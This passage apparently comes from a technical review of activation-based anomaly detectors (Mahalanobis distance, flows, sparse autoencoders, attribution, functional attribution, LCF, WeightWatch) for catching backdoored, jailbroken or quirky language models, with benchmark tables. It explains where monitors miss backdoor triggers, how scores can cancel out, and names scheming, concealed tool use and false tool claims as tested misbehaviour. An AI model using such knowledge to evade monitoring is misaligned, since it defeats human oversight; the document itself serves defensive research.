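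The rule improved the detection of harmful requests in Anthropic's work but did worse on quirky models. Mallen and colleagues tried it on the outputs of seven kinds of probe, and the average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06 for each. The largest drop was on natural language inference, where the five supervised probes fell from at least 0.97 to between 0.68 and 0.84. They describe the rule as subtracting the diagonal from the covariance matrix. If they did this before inverting the matrix, they tested a different score, which would rank the two example points in the opposite order. Johnston and colleagues dropped the rule after it performed poorly in preliminary experiments.

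### Normalising flows

A Gaussian may be too simple to describe how activations are distributed. A normalising flow, which is trained to map activations to a simple distribution, can learn a more complicated shape. EleutherAI already had flows trained on layers 23 and 29 of the base Llama 3.1 8B model and applied them to the quirky fine-tuned versions. The team scored each transformed activation in two ways, by its density under the flow's simple distribution and by its Mahalanobis distance from the transformed trusted data.

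| Llama data set | Distance, original activations | Flow, density | Flow, distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.489 | 0.999 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.426 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 0.964 | 0.497 | 0.965 |
| Population | 0.491 | 0.472 | 0.475 |
| Hemisphere | 0.517 | 0.497 | 0.491 |
| Sentiment | 0.541 | 0.565 | 0.553 |
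| Natural language inference | 0.532 | 0.522 | 0.542 |
| SciQ | 0.365 | 0.457 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.741 | 0.581 | 0.737 |

EleutherAI was surprised that the two distance columns matched so closely. An invertible linear map would leave the Mahalanobis distance unchanged, but a flow is nonlinear, and the team expected it to change the distribution considerably. The flow may be nearly linear in the small region where the quirky prompts lie. Alternatively, most of these results may be insensitive to distortion, because it would not bring very distant anomalies close or make indistinguishable ones detectable. Modular addition and SciQ are more sensitive tests because their results are neither perfect nor at chance. Their scores also match across the two columns, which slightly favours the first explanation.

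The density probably did badly because it doesn't use the trusted data. It measures how unusual an activation is for the base model, and both Alice's and Bob's prompts may be unusual by that standard. EleutherAI concludes that either the fine-tuning or the quirky prompts moved the activations away from the distribution the flow had learned.

The Gaussian model used earlier shows how much such a move can weaken detection. Suppose Bob's prompts differ from Alice's by 20 standard deviations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A distance fitted to Alice's prompts has an AUROC of 0.999. If the detector instead measures from an old centre, 200 standard deviations from Alice's prompts and perpendicular to the shift from Alice to Bob, the AUROC falls to 0.75. If the angle between the two shifts is 96 degrees instead of 90, it falls to 0.23, because Bob's prompts are then slightly closer to the old centre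 than Alice's are.

A similar reversal seems to have happened on subtraction. The density had an AUROC of 0.906 at layer 23, but the average over layers was 0.507. If that average covers just the two layers with flows, the AUROC at layer 29 was about 0.11, which would mean the activations there separated the two characters well but the density ranked them in the wrong order.

The density score may also have been incomplete. The log density of an original activation x under a flow is

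log p(x) = log p₀(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

Here f is the flow's map, p₀ is the simple distribution and J(x) is the matrix of partial derivatives of f. The determinant of J(x) measures how much the flow stretches the space around x. EleutherAI mentions only the first term, while Johnston and colleagues describe the score as the density of the activations, which would include both. The second term varies between inputs, so leaving it out can change their ranking.

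### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few features in a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers use these features because many correspond to recognisable concepts. EleutherAI thought anomalies might be easier to detect from these features, since the two ways of answering might use different concepts.

The team tried two scores on features from autoencoders trained on the same two layers of base Llama. The first, the diagonal Mahalanobis distance, averaged 0.729. The second counts how many of a test prompt's active features were not active on any trusted prompt. If a prompt activates 50 features and 46 of them occurred in the trusted data, it scores 4. This count averaged 0.737, almost the same as the distance on raw activations, and it doesn't use a mean or a covariance matrix.

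On four arithmetic data sets the count had an AUROC of 1.000, so every Bob prompt activated more new features than every Alice prompt, even though the names in both were new. On sentiment its AUROC was 0.454, compared with 0.541 for the raw distance. One limitation may be that the autoencoders came from the base model, so their dictionaries may have no feature for a distinction the model learned only during quirky fine-tuning.

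### Attribution patching

An activation may contain information that the model doesn't use in its answer. Attribution patching instead estimates how much each part of the network affects the answer. Transformers have attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one could measure a head's effect by replacing its output with its average output and running the model again. Doing this for each of Mistral's 1,024 heads would require 1,024 extra runs per prompt. Attribution patching approximates all of these effects from one forward and one backward pass:

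effect ≈ (ō − o)ᵀ g

Here o is the head's output on this prompt, ō is its average output, and g is the gradient of the model's preference for "yes" over "no" with respect to that output. Each layer then gives a list of 32 effects, one per head, to which one can apply the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor. (The functional attribution of Keenan and colleagues, which changes the model's weights, is a different technique.)

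On Llama, attribution averaged 0.639 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.730 with the local outlier factor, below the 0.741 and 0.762 for activations. On Mistral, attribution averaged 0.814 and 0.837 without the squaring task, just below the 0.816 and 0.846 for activations. The paper calls attribution worse overall, but its published Mistral averages for attribution, 0.827 and 0.850, are slightly higher than those for activations because they include squaring, for which it lists no Mistral result on activations.

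Attribution did much better on natural language inference with Mistral. The local outlier factor scored 0.957 on the effects and 0.513 on the activations, so the improvement came from the features, not the scoring rule. Bob answers these questions by checking whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "not" or "never". Mistral's activations may represent the negation word for both characters, even though only Bob's answer depends on it. Bob's reliance on the word would then be hard to detect from activations but easy to detect from effects. The same reasoning suggests that attribution should also work on sentiment, where Bob looks for positive words, but there it scored below 0.5 on Mistral with either rule.

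On Llama, attribution did help with sentiment. The local outlier factor scored 0.659 on the effects and 0.741 on a variant called probe shift, which also uses each head's estimated effect on a probe trained to predict the model's answer from an intermediate layer. But the results depended heavily on the scoring rule and the layer. With the Mahalanobis distance, the effects scored 0.809 at layer 31 and 0.322 when combined across layers.

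Measuring only attention heads may also miss the most important parts of the model. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI took pairs of prompts that were identical except for the character and swapped activations between them. On several data sets, a connection between the feed-forward blocks (which process each token separately) of Mistral's last two layers contributed heavily to switching the behaviour. This method can't serve as a detector because it requires known Bob prompts, but the result suggests that better features might exist.

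### Correlated results, and the failure to combine them

Johnston and colleagues measured each detector's AUROC on every combination of data set and layer, then correlated these AUROCs between detectors. The Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with the local outlier factor on activations and 0.99 with the autoencoder count, but only 0.60 with the local outlier factor on attribution effects. They suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

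The correlations support a weaker conclusion, that these detectors succeed and fail on the same data sets. Two detectors that both have an AUROC of 0.8 on a data set could still miss different prompts. Much of the agreement also comes from the contrast between arithmetic and non-arithmetic results. The distance and the autoencoder count have a correlation of 0.99 across the ten combined results for Llama, but 0.47 across the five non-arithmetic ones. The second figure is rough because these results are few and mostly near chance.

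The lower correlation for attribution suggests that combining it with activations might help. There were a number of cases in which activations did no better than chance and attribution did modestly better, and far fewer of the reverse. EleutherAI tried two combinations on Mistral, using the Mahalanobis distance throughout. One joined the effects and the activations into a single vector before computing the distance, and the other averaged two separate distances:

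| Mistral data set | Activations | Attribution | Joined vector | Averaged distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 | 0.927 | 1.000 | 0.939 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.666 | 0.997 | 0.851 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.404 | 0.586 | 0.435 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.548 | 0.599 | 0.549 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.908 | 0.468 | 0.909 |

Across all data sets, the joined vector averaged 0.850 and the averaged distances 0.843, both below the 0.871 for activations alone. On most data sets, the joined vector did about as well as activations and the averaged distances did about as well as attribution, so neither method consistently matched whichever of the two features did better.

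The number of coordinates can explain the result for the joined vector. In the Gaussian model, an anomaly that adds 32 to the squared distance computed from 32 effects gives an AUROC of about 0.98. After adding 4,096 activation coordinates that carry no signal, the same anomaly gives only 0.60, because the random variation from the extra coordinates is larger than the 32 the anomaly adds. Averaging the two distances avoids this problem, but the distance that varies more can dominate the average, as it can in averages over layers. Here that seems to have been the attribution distance.

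Choosing the better of the two for each of the same nine data sets would have raised the average from 0.871 to 0.909, but that choice again requires labelled anomalies.

### Offline scores

An offline detector can compare the test batch as a whole with the trusted data. In principle this is a big advantage. Let p be the density of normal inputs, a the density of anomalies, and ε the share of anomalies in the batch. If the normal test inputs follow the same distribution as the trusted data, the density of the batch divided by that of the trusted data is

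((1 − ε)p(x) + εa(x)) / p(x) = 1 − ε + ε a(x)/p(x)

This score rises with a(x)/p(x), the ratio that best separates anomalies from normal inputs, so in principle it could rank the inputs as well as any score could, without labels. In practice, one has to estimate both densities, and in the quirky-model test the normal inputs also change from easy to hard questions.

Johnston and colleagues tried this ratio with one Gaussian fitted to the trusted data and another to the test batch. The ratio averaged 0.828 on Mistral. A mixture model, which starts from the same two Gaussians and repeatedly reassigns the test inputs between them, averaged 0.778.

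The quantum entropy score did better. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, developed it to find poisoned images in a training set. They had no trusted data and assumed that poisoned images were rare, so they had to estimate the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated data. The version for quirky models uses the trusted data instead:

1. Whiten the test activations with the trusted mean and covariance matrix, so that normal activations would have a variance of 1 in every direction. Call a whitened activation z.
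2. Compute the covariance matrix C of the whitened test batch. Directions in which its variance is above 1 have excess variance, which a group of similar anomalies would produce.
3. Give each direction a weight that grows with its excess variance, using the matrix Q = exp(α(C − I) / (‖C‖ − 1)), where I is the identity matrix, ‖C‖ is the largest variance in any direction and α sets how strongly to favour the directions with the most excess.
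4. Score each input by zᵀQz / Tr(Q), a weighted average of its squared coordinates.

When α is 0, all directions have equal weight and the score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the single direction with the most excess variance. Hayase and colleagues set α to 4. In one test, they added 250 poisoned images with two kinds of trigger and removed the 375 images with the highest scores. Scoring with equal weights (α = 0) left 69 poisoned images in the data, scoring with only the top direction left 97, and scoring with α = 4 left 30.

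The weighting makes a shift in one direction easier to detect than it is with the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose half of the batch is shifted by 5 standard deviations along one of 4,096 directions. The average squared coordinate along that direction is then 13.5 instead of 1. With α = 4, this direction gets about 55 times the weight of any other, and the AUROC rises from 0.58 to over 0.99 if the batch is large enough to estimate C well.

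On the quirky models, the quantum entropy score averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama, the highest average for either model. (EleutherAI's second update describes this detector as having access to easy quirky examples, whereas the first update and the paper describe an unlabelled test batch.) The gains were mostly on a few data sets:

| Data set | Mistral, distance | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, distance | Llama, quantum entropy |
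|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.975 | 0.541 | 0.789 |
| Natural language inference | 0.568 | 0.814 | 0.532 | 0.571 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.637 | 0.365 | 0.386 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 1.000 | 0.517 | 0.622 |
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.491 | 0.538 |

The sentiment results show that Llama's activations differed between Alice's and Bob's prompts. The Mahalanobis distance missed this difference because it weights every whitened direction equally.

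Detection on Population remained near chance on Llama, even though the model had learned both roles. The change from easy to hard questions may explain this. If that change shifts the whole batch by 20 standard deviations in one direction, the formula above gives that direction an excess variance of 400 and the highest weight, while a perpendicular shift of 5 standard deviations in half of the batch adds only 12.5 and gets almost no extra weight. Centring the batch on its own mean before computing C would remove the common shift, and EleutherAI's version may already do this.

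The quirky-model test is unusually favourable to offline scores, because Bob's prompts are common in the batch and all follow the same rule. When anomalies are rare, their excess variance can disappear among the chance fluctuations of C. By a standard result on random matrices, the top direction of a batch of n inputs reveals a shift only if the excess variance is above about √(d/n). For a shift of 5 standard deviations in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum batch size depends strongly on how many inputs share it:

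| Share of the batch with the same shift | Excess variance | Minimum batch size |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5 | about 26 |
| 1% | 0.25 | about 65,500 |
| 0.5% | 0.125 | about 262,000 |

The last row also applies to a batch where half the inputs are anomalous and the anomalies are split equally among 100 kinds, each shifted in a direction perpendicular to the others.

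## How does the score fare on backdoors and other misbehaviour?

Quirky models give ordinary-looking answers to ordinary questions, so a detector must rely almost entirely on the model's internal processing. Other tests use misbehaviour that is easier to notice, such as hostile replies, jailbreaks and harmful advice. The Mahalanobis score often does better on these, with AUROCs above 0.9. However, it was close to chance on one backdoor that the model had learned thoroughly.

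### Two triggers for the same reply

Keenan and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to give the same hostile reply to two kinds of trigger. The simple trigger is a fixed tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". For the complex trigger, every prompt contains a short biography of the user, and the model gives the hostile reply if the user is a software engineer. No single word marks these prompts, so the model has to infer the user's job from the biography.

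They fitted the Mahalanobis detector to about 4,400 clean prompts at eight layers, with a little shrinkage. The comparison includes Mahalanobis++, which scales activations to length one, and two other detectors that use activations. TED follows how an input's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer, and the autoencoder scores an activation by how badly a trained network reconstructs it. The last column is their own method. The figures are AUROCs:

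| Model and trigger | Training examples | Triggered prompts with the hostile reply | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | TED | Autoencoder | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.770 | 0.544 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.928 | 0.932 | 0.801 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.953 | 0.972 | 0.956 | 1.000 |
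| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.731 | 0.832 | 0.988 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, tag | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.974 | 0.830 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, biography | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.581 | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.982 |

On Gemma, as on Llama, the score for the simple trigger improved with training. On Gemma it kept improving after the share of hostile replies had levelled off at 98%, so the activations were still moving apart. The trigger tag can't explain the rise, because it was present at every checkpoint. But the tag never appears in the trusted prompts, so a detector could partly be reacting to the unfamiliar text. Scoring the tagged prompts on the model before fine-tuning would show how much the tag contributes by itself.

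With the biography trigger, the Mahalanobis score was only just better than chance. Random scores on a test of this size would give AUROCs with a standard deviation of about 0.023. Scaling the activations to length one hardly helped. The model gave the hostile reply to 97% of triggered prompts, so weak learning doesn't explain the poor detection. The activations may still contain the information needed to detect the trigger. In the Gaussian model used earlier, with Gemma's 2,304 coordinates, a shift of 3.6 standard deviations along one direction gives an AUROC of 0.554, while a detector that measured only that direction would reach 0.995.

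Models trained to hide from activation-based detectors also lower the score.

### Functional attribution

Keenan and colleagues' own method makes its slightly altered copies of the model by taking small steps in weight space:

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − (ε/2) [β∇L(wₜ) + γ(wₜ − w*)] + √ε ηₜ

Here w* is the original set of weights, L is the loss on a set of trusted examples, and ηₜ is Gaussian noise that moves the weights around. The other two terms keep the trusted loss low and the copy close to the original. The step size is set by ε, and the strengths of these two terms are set by β and γ.

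For each copy, the method records the loss on further trusted examples and on the test input. It treats the original model's output as the correct answer, so it needs no label for the test input. It then correlates the test input's losses across the copies with those of each trusted example and averages the correlations. A low average marks the input as anomalous.

Suppose a trusted example has losses of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.4 under five copies. A new input with losses of 1.1, 1.4, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.3 has a correlation of 1 with it, because the two sets of losses rise and fall together. An input with losses of 0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 has a correlation of 0 with it, so the model presumably produces its output there by a different mechanism.

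The theory behind this resembles the Mahalanobis formula. For small changes in the weights, the covariance between two inputs' losses is approximately

g₁ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g₂

where g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of the two losses and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the trusted loss. As with D², the inverse gives most weight to directions in which something about the trusted data barely varies. These are now directions in weight space along which the trusted loss stays flat. A backdoor that leaves normal behaviour intact should depend mostly on such directions, while normal inputs share the others. The product of their gradients should therefore be small.

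Keenan and colleagues checked this on a network with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared gradient on normal inputs and 1,605 on backdoored inputs. They have not yet confirmed this pattern in large models.

Functional attribution scored at least 0.98 in every row of the table, but it wasn't the best method for every kind of anomaly. When the normal data were CIFAR-10 photographs and the anomalies were similar but unfamiliar photographs, its online version had an AUROC of 86.5%, compared with 84.2% for the Mahalanobis distance and 90.6% for a simple nearest-neighbour method.

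### A cheap screen before an expensive check

Functional attribution with 1,000 copies took about 12 seconds per input on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, using one H100 processor. The activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest screening inputs with a fast detector set to a low threshold, then running functional attribution on the inputs it flags.

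Checking 10,000 inputs on Gemma would take about 33 hours, or about seven if the first screen sent only 20% of them to the better detector. But the second stage can only confirm anomalies that the first one flags. If we assume that normal and triggered scores follow Gaussians with equal spread, a screen with an AUROC of 0.943 that flags 20% of normal inputs would flag 92% of triggered ones. For the biography trigger, where the AUROC is 0.554, it would flag only 26% and discard the rest before the second stage.

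### Measuring changes between layers

LCF, the method from *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, applies the diagonal distance to what each layer adds to the residual stream, which is the difference between successive layers' activations. Suppose a coordinate normally averages 100 at one layer, with a standard deviation of 10, and the next layer adds 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. An input with values of 95 and 98 looks normal at both layers, but the change of 3 is 20 standard deviations above the average change.

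Taking differences between successive layers would not change the Mahalanobis distance if it used a full covariance matrix across all layers, because the first layer's activation and the successive differences are an invertible linear transformation of the original activations. LCF benefits from taking differences because its first stage ignores correlations, including the strong ones between neighbouring layers.

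The main test covered 14 backdoors in each of four models:

| Model | Triggered prompts missed, all backdoors | Missed, after exclusions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 6.8% | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.4% | 4.2% | 12.5% |

The excluded cases are one backdoor in Llama and one in Qwen2.5-14B, where LCF missed about 77% of triggered prompts. Both models also gave backdoor-like answers to clean prompts, so the detector had no clear contrast to find. Excluding these cases is reasonable for judging the detector, but a defender would still have a misbehaving model.

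LCF also did well on attacks that involve no special training of the model. It flagged 92–100% of role-play jailbreaks written from a well-known template, 62–100% of softer role-play prompts, and 65.5–99% of prompts with computer-optimised suffixes. The control prompts were harmful requests with the jailbreak framing removed. LCF flagged 27% of these on Llama and 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, so on the larger model it was partly detecting the topic. In mechanistic anomaly detection, flagging such a request is a false alarm if the model refuses it in the usual way.

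Results on prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in material the model has to process, suggest something similar. When the hidden instructions contained malicious code, LCF caught all of them in emails, where code is out of place. In questions about code, it caught 43% on Llama, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B.

The signal was strongest in the first few layers for jailbreaks, in the middle layers for prompt injections, and usually in later layers for backdoors. An anomaly in the earliest layers probably reflects unusual text more than unusual processing.

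### A benchmark of unfamiliar misbehaviour

Feng and colleagues published the MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) benchmark in May 2026. Existing guard models were trained on examples of most known kinds of misbehaviour, so the team trained its own on about 85,000 conversations that leave out seven of those kinds. Four of the seven test sets have unusual prompts, and the other three have unusual replies to familiar prompts. The team fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of safe conversations, then measured each test conversation's Mahalanobis distance from it.

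The monitor weights the distance before adding it to the guard's score:

combined score = guard score + λ × distance

Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that doesn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. They also tried perplexity, which measures how badly a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the text. The table shows the share of misbehaviour caught with Gemma 2 9B when the monitor flags 1% of familiar safe conversations:

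| Misbehaviour | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tool use | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Concealed tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
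| Controlling the user | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The published averages are higher, at 38.8%, 43.1%, 44.8% and 45.7%, because they also include familiar unsafe conversations, and every version catches about 91% of those. Either way, the Mahalanobis distance was the most useful single addition on this model. The benchmark only tests the distance alongside a guard model, so the 6.8-point gain is the best measure of its contribution.

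Most of that gain depends on taking activations from the trained guard model. Activations from the original pre-trained model at the same token give an average of 32.1% over the seven kinds, barely above the guard alone. Using a larger model helped less consistently. Within the Gemma family, the monitor with the Mahalanobis distance improved from 25.1% at 2 billion parameters to 38.1% at 9 billion, then fell to 35.9% at 27 billion. Feng and colleagues suspect that the largest model needed different training settings.

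Detection was weakest for insecure code and deception about tools. In a plot of the Qwen2.5-32B guard model's activations, these conversations lie far from the familiar ones, and Feng and colleagues conclude that the distance helps most on such data. Their conclusion holds for relative improvement, which is infinite for insecure code because the guard alone caught none. The absolute gain on that model was much larger for jailbreaks, where the distance raised detection from 32.0% to 54.2%, than for insecure code, where it raised detection from 0% to 3.2%.

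Part of the problem may be that the monitor adds the two scores. It was meant to raise an alarm if a conversation looks either unsafe or unfamiliar, but in a sum, a low score can cancel a high one. If the alarm threshold is 5, a conversation that gets −8 from the guard and 6 from the distance totals −2 and passes. A guard model that has only seen harmless function calls could give a score low enough to cancel a high distance. Separate thresholds would avoid this, but the two detectors would then have to share the 1% allowance for false alarms.

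### When harmless inputs look stranger than harmful ones

Feng and colleagues also translated ordinary safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the monitor flagged 98.4% when it also used the Mahalanobis distance.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's trusted data reduced this to 7.6%, with no loss in average detection of misbehaviour. A few examples can have this effect because D² divides each squared shift by the variance in its direction. For example, if a change of language shifts activations by 100 standard deviations in one direction, it adds 10,000 to D². Including 20 Swahili examples among 40,000 trusted conversations raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about 6, so the same shift adds only about 1,700. However large the shift, it can't add more than about 40,000/20, or 2,000.

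The fix is easy once someone has noticed the false alarms and checked that the flagged conversations are harmless. But it would also make the detector less sensitive to harmful conversations in Swahili, and MOOD doesn't include any.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* provides a test of the Mahalanobis distance without a guard model. The researchers fitted it to about 206,000 safe examples for each of six language models, using the activation at the last token of the model's reply. They then tested it on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks:

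| Model | AUROC | Unsafe inputs caught with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 26% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 42% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 46% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 46% |

The AUROC poorly predicts the share of unsafe inputs caught, shown in the last column. The detector has a slightly higher AUROC on Llama than on Gemma, but it catches far fewer unsafe inputs on Llama. A linear probe trained on labelled unsafe examples caught at least 88% of unsafe inputs on every model.

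These safe test examples came from the same sources as the trusted data. The paper then adds two unfamiliar kinds of harmless text to the test of another detector, which measures distance from the nearest cluster of sparse autoencoder features. Without this text, that detector had done about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on average over the five larger models. With it, the detector's AUROC fell to between 0.265 and 0.750 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so harmless inputs tended to score higher than harmful ones. Adjusting the scores within each cluster raised the AUROC to at least 0.962, but this used 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, so the detector no longer relied on safe examples alone.

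### Comparing the model with another model

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, argue that activation-based monitoring is limited by the data used to collect the activations. A backdoor is by design absent from ordinary prompts, so ordinary prompts may say little about it. Their method, WeightWatch, instead compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of the model it came from. For a weight matrix W, the change is

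ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_original = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition, which splits the change into separate parts, largest first. The vectors uᵢ are directions in which fine-tuning changed the matrix's output. WeightWatch takes the top 20 from each of two matrices in every layer and measures the angle between each one and each token's activation. It flags an input if any angle falls outside the range seen so far, then widens the range to include that angle. False alarms become rarer over time, because a new normal input is less likely to fall outside the range.

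On 13 backdoored models, WeightWatch flagged between 44% and 100% of triggered completions the first time they appeared, with a false-alarm rate below 1.2%. Unlike the Mahalanobis score, it has a short list of directions in which a newly learned behaviour is likely to appear. Knowing the direction can make a nearly invisible shift obvious, as the earlier calculations showed. Fine-tuning with LoRA at rank 16, as Keenan and colleagues did, can change each matrix in at most 16 directions. However, the defender needs the original model to find them. Without it, results ranged from perfect detection to near chance.

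The critique applies only partly to the Mahalanobis distance. Zhong and Raghunathan's case study used principal component analysis, which failed to separate triggered from ordinary prompts even when the data included 100 triggered prompts, one for every ten ordinary ones. But principal component analysis finds the directions in which data vary most, while the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive in the directions in which trusted data vary least. The Mahalanobis distance also needs no triggered examples, and it worked well on the simple tag. Its need for representative normal data is a weakness, as the Swahili test shows.

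Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compare a suspect model's activations with those of a second model instead of a fixed mean. They train a publicly available model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts, then look for prompts on which the two still differ. One of their suspect models quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. The triggered prompts scored 204 standard deviations above the benign average, and similar prompts without the trigger scored 3.7. On a backdoor with a simple deployment tag, the gap was much smaller, at 14.9 against 6.1. In principle this method should help with unusual but harmless inputs, because the second model, unlike a fixed mean, can adapt its activations to the input.

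### Adversarial images and failing robots

EleutherAI ran an exploratory test on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The Mahalanobis distance detected them with an AUROC of around 0.8 on a standard classifier, depending on the layer, but did no better than chance on a robust classifier, which is trained to resist such alterations. A likely reason is that robust training makes small changes to an image cause only small changes in the activations. A detector based on estimated effects did slightly better than chance on the robust classifier. EleutherAI didn't test whether an attacker could alter an image to fool both the classifier and the detector.

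Detecting when a robot is failing at its task is a more practical test. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) studies fine-tuned models that turn camera images and instructions into actions. It compares the Mahalanobis distance, computed separately at each token, with two methods that require training another network. One of these methods did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance on most real-world tasks, and the other was inconsistent. The paper recommends the Mahalanobis distance as a default because it is simpler and needs no further training.

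### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from how strictly each study sets the threshold. Consider a detector with an AUROC of 0.943, again assuming Gaussian scores with equal spread. It would catch 88% of anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 15%, close to LCF's, but only 46% with the 1% rate used in MOOD. Feng and colleagues see a similar effect. With the familiar unsafe conversations included, their combined monitor's average rises to 56.3% if the false-alarm rate is 2%. (For 1%, the paper gives both 43.1% and 44.8%.)

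What varies in the trusted data most likely explains the gap between Keenan and colleagues' two triggers on Gemma. Different thresholds can't explain it, because the model, the reply and the metric are the same for both triggers. No trusted prompt contains the deployment tag, so the tag should stand out, much as the name "Bob" would when every trusted prompt names Alice. In the biography test, trusted prompts describe people with many jobs, so the detector treats variation between jobs as normal and a software engineer doesn't stand out. The same reasoning explains why LCF found malicious code easily among emails but less easily among questions about code, and why a few Swahili conversations made the language look normal.

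The rising scores for the simple tag suggest that detection also depends on how thoroughly the model has learned the behaviour. But the biography trigger, like the quirky sentiment data, was hard to detect even though the model had learned the behaviour well. More training may enlarge the shift in activations without moving it to a direction in which trusted activations vary little. One could test this by scoring the biography backdoor at several points during training, as Keenan and colleagues did with the tag, and then repeating the test with trusted prompts that all describe users with the same job.
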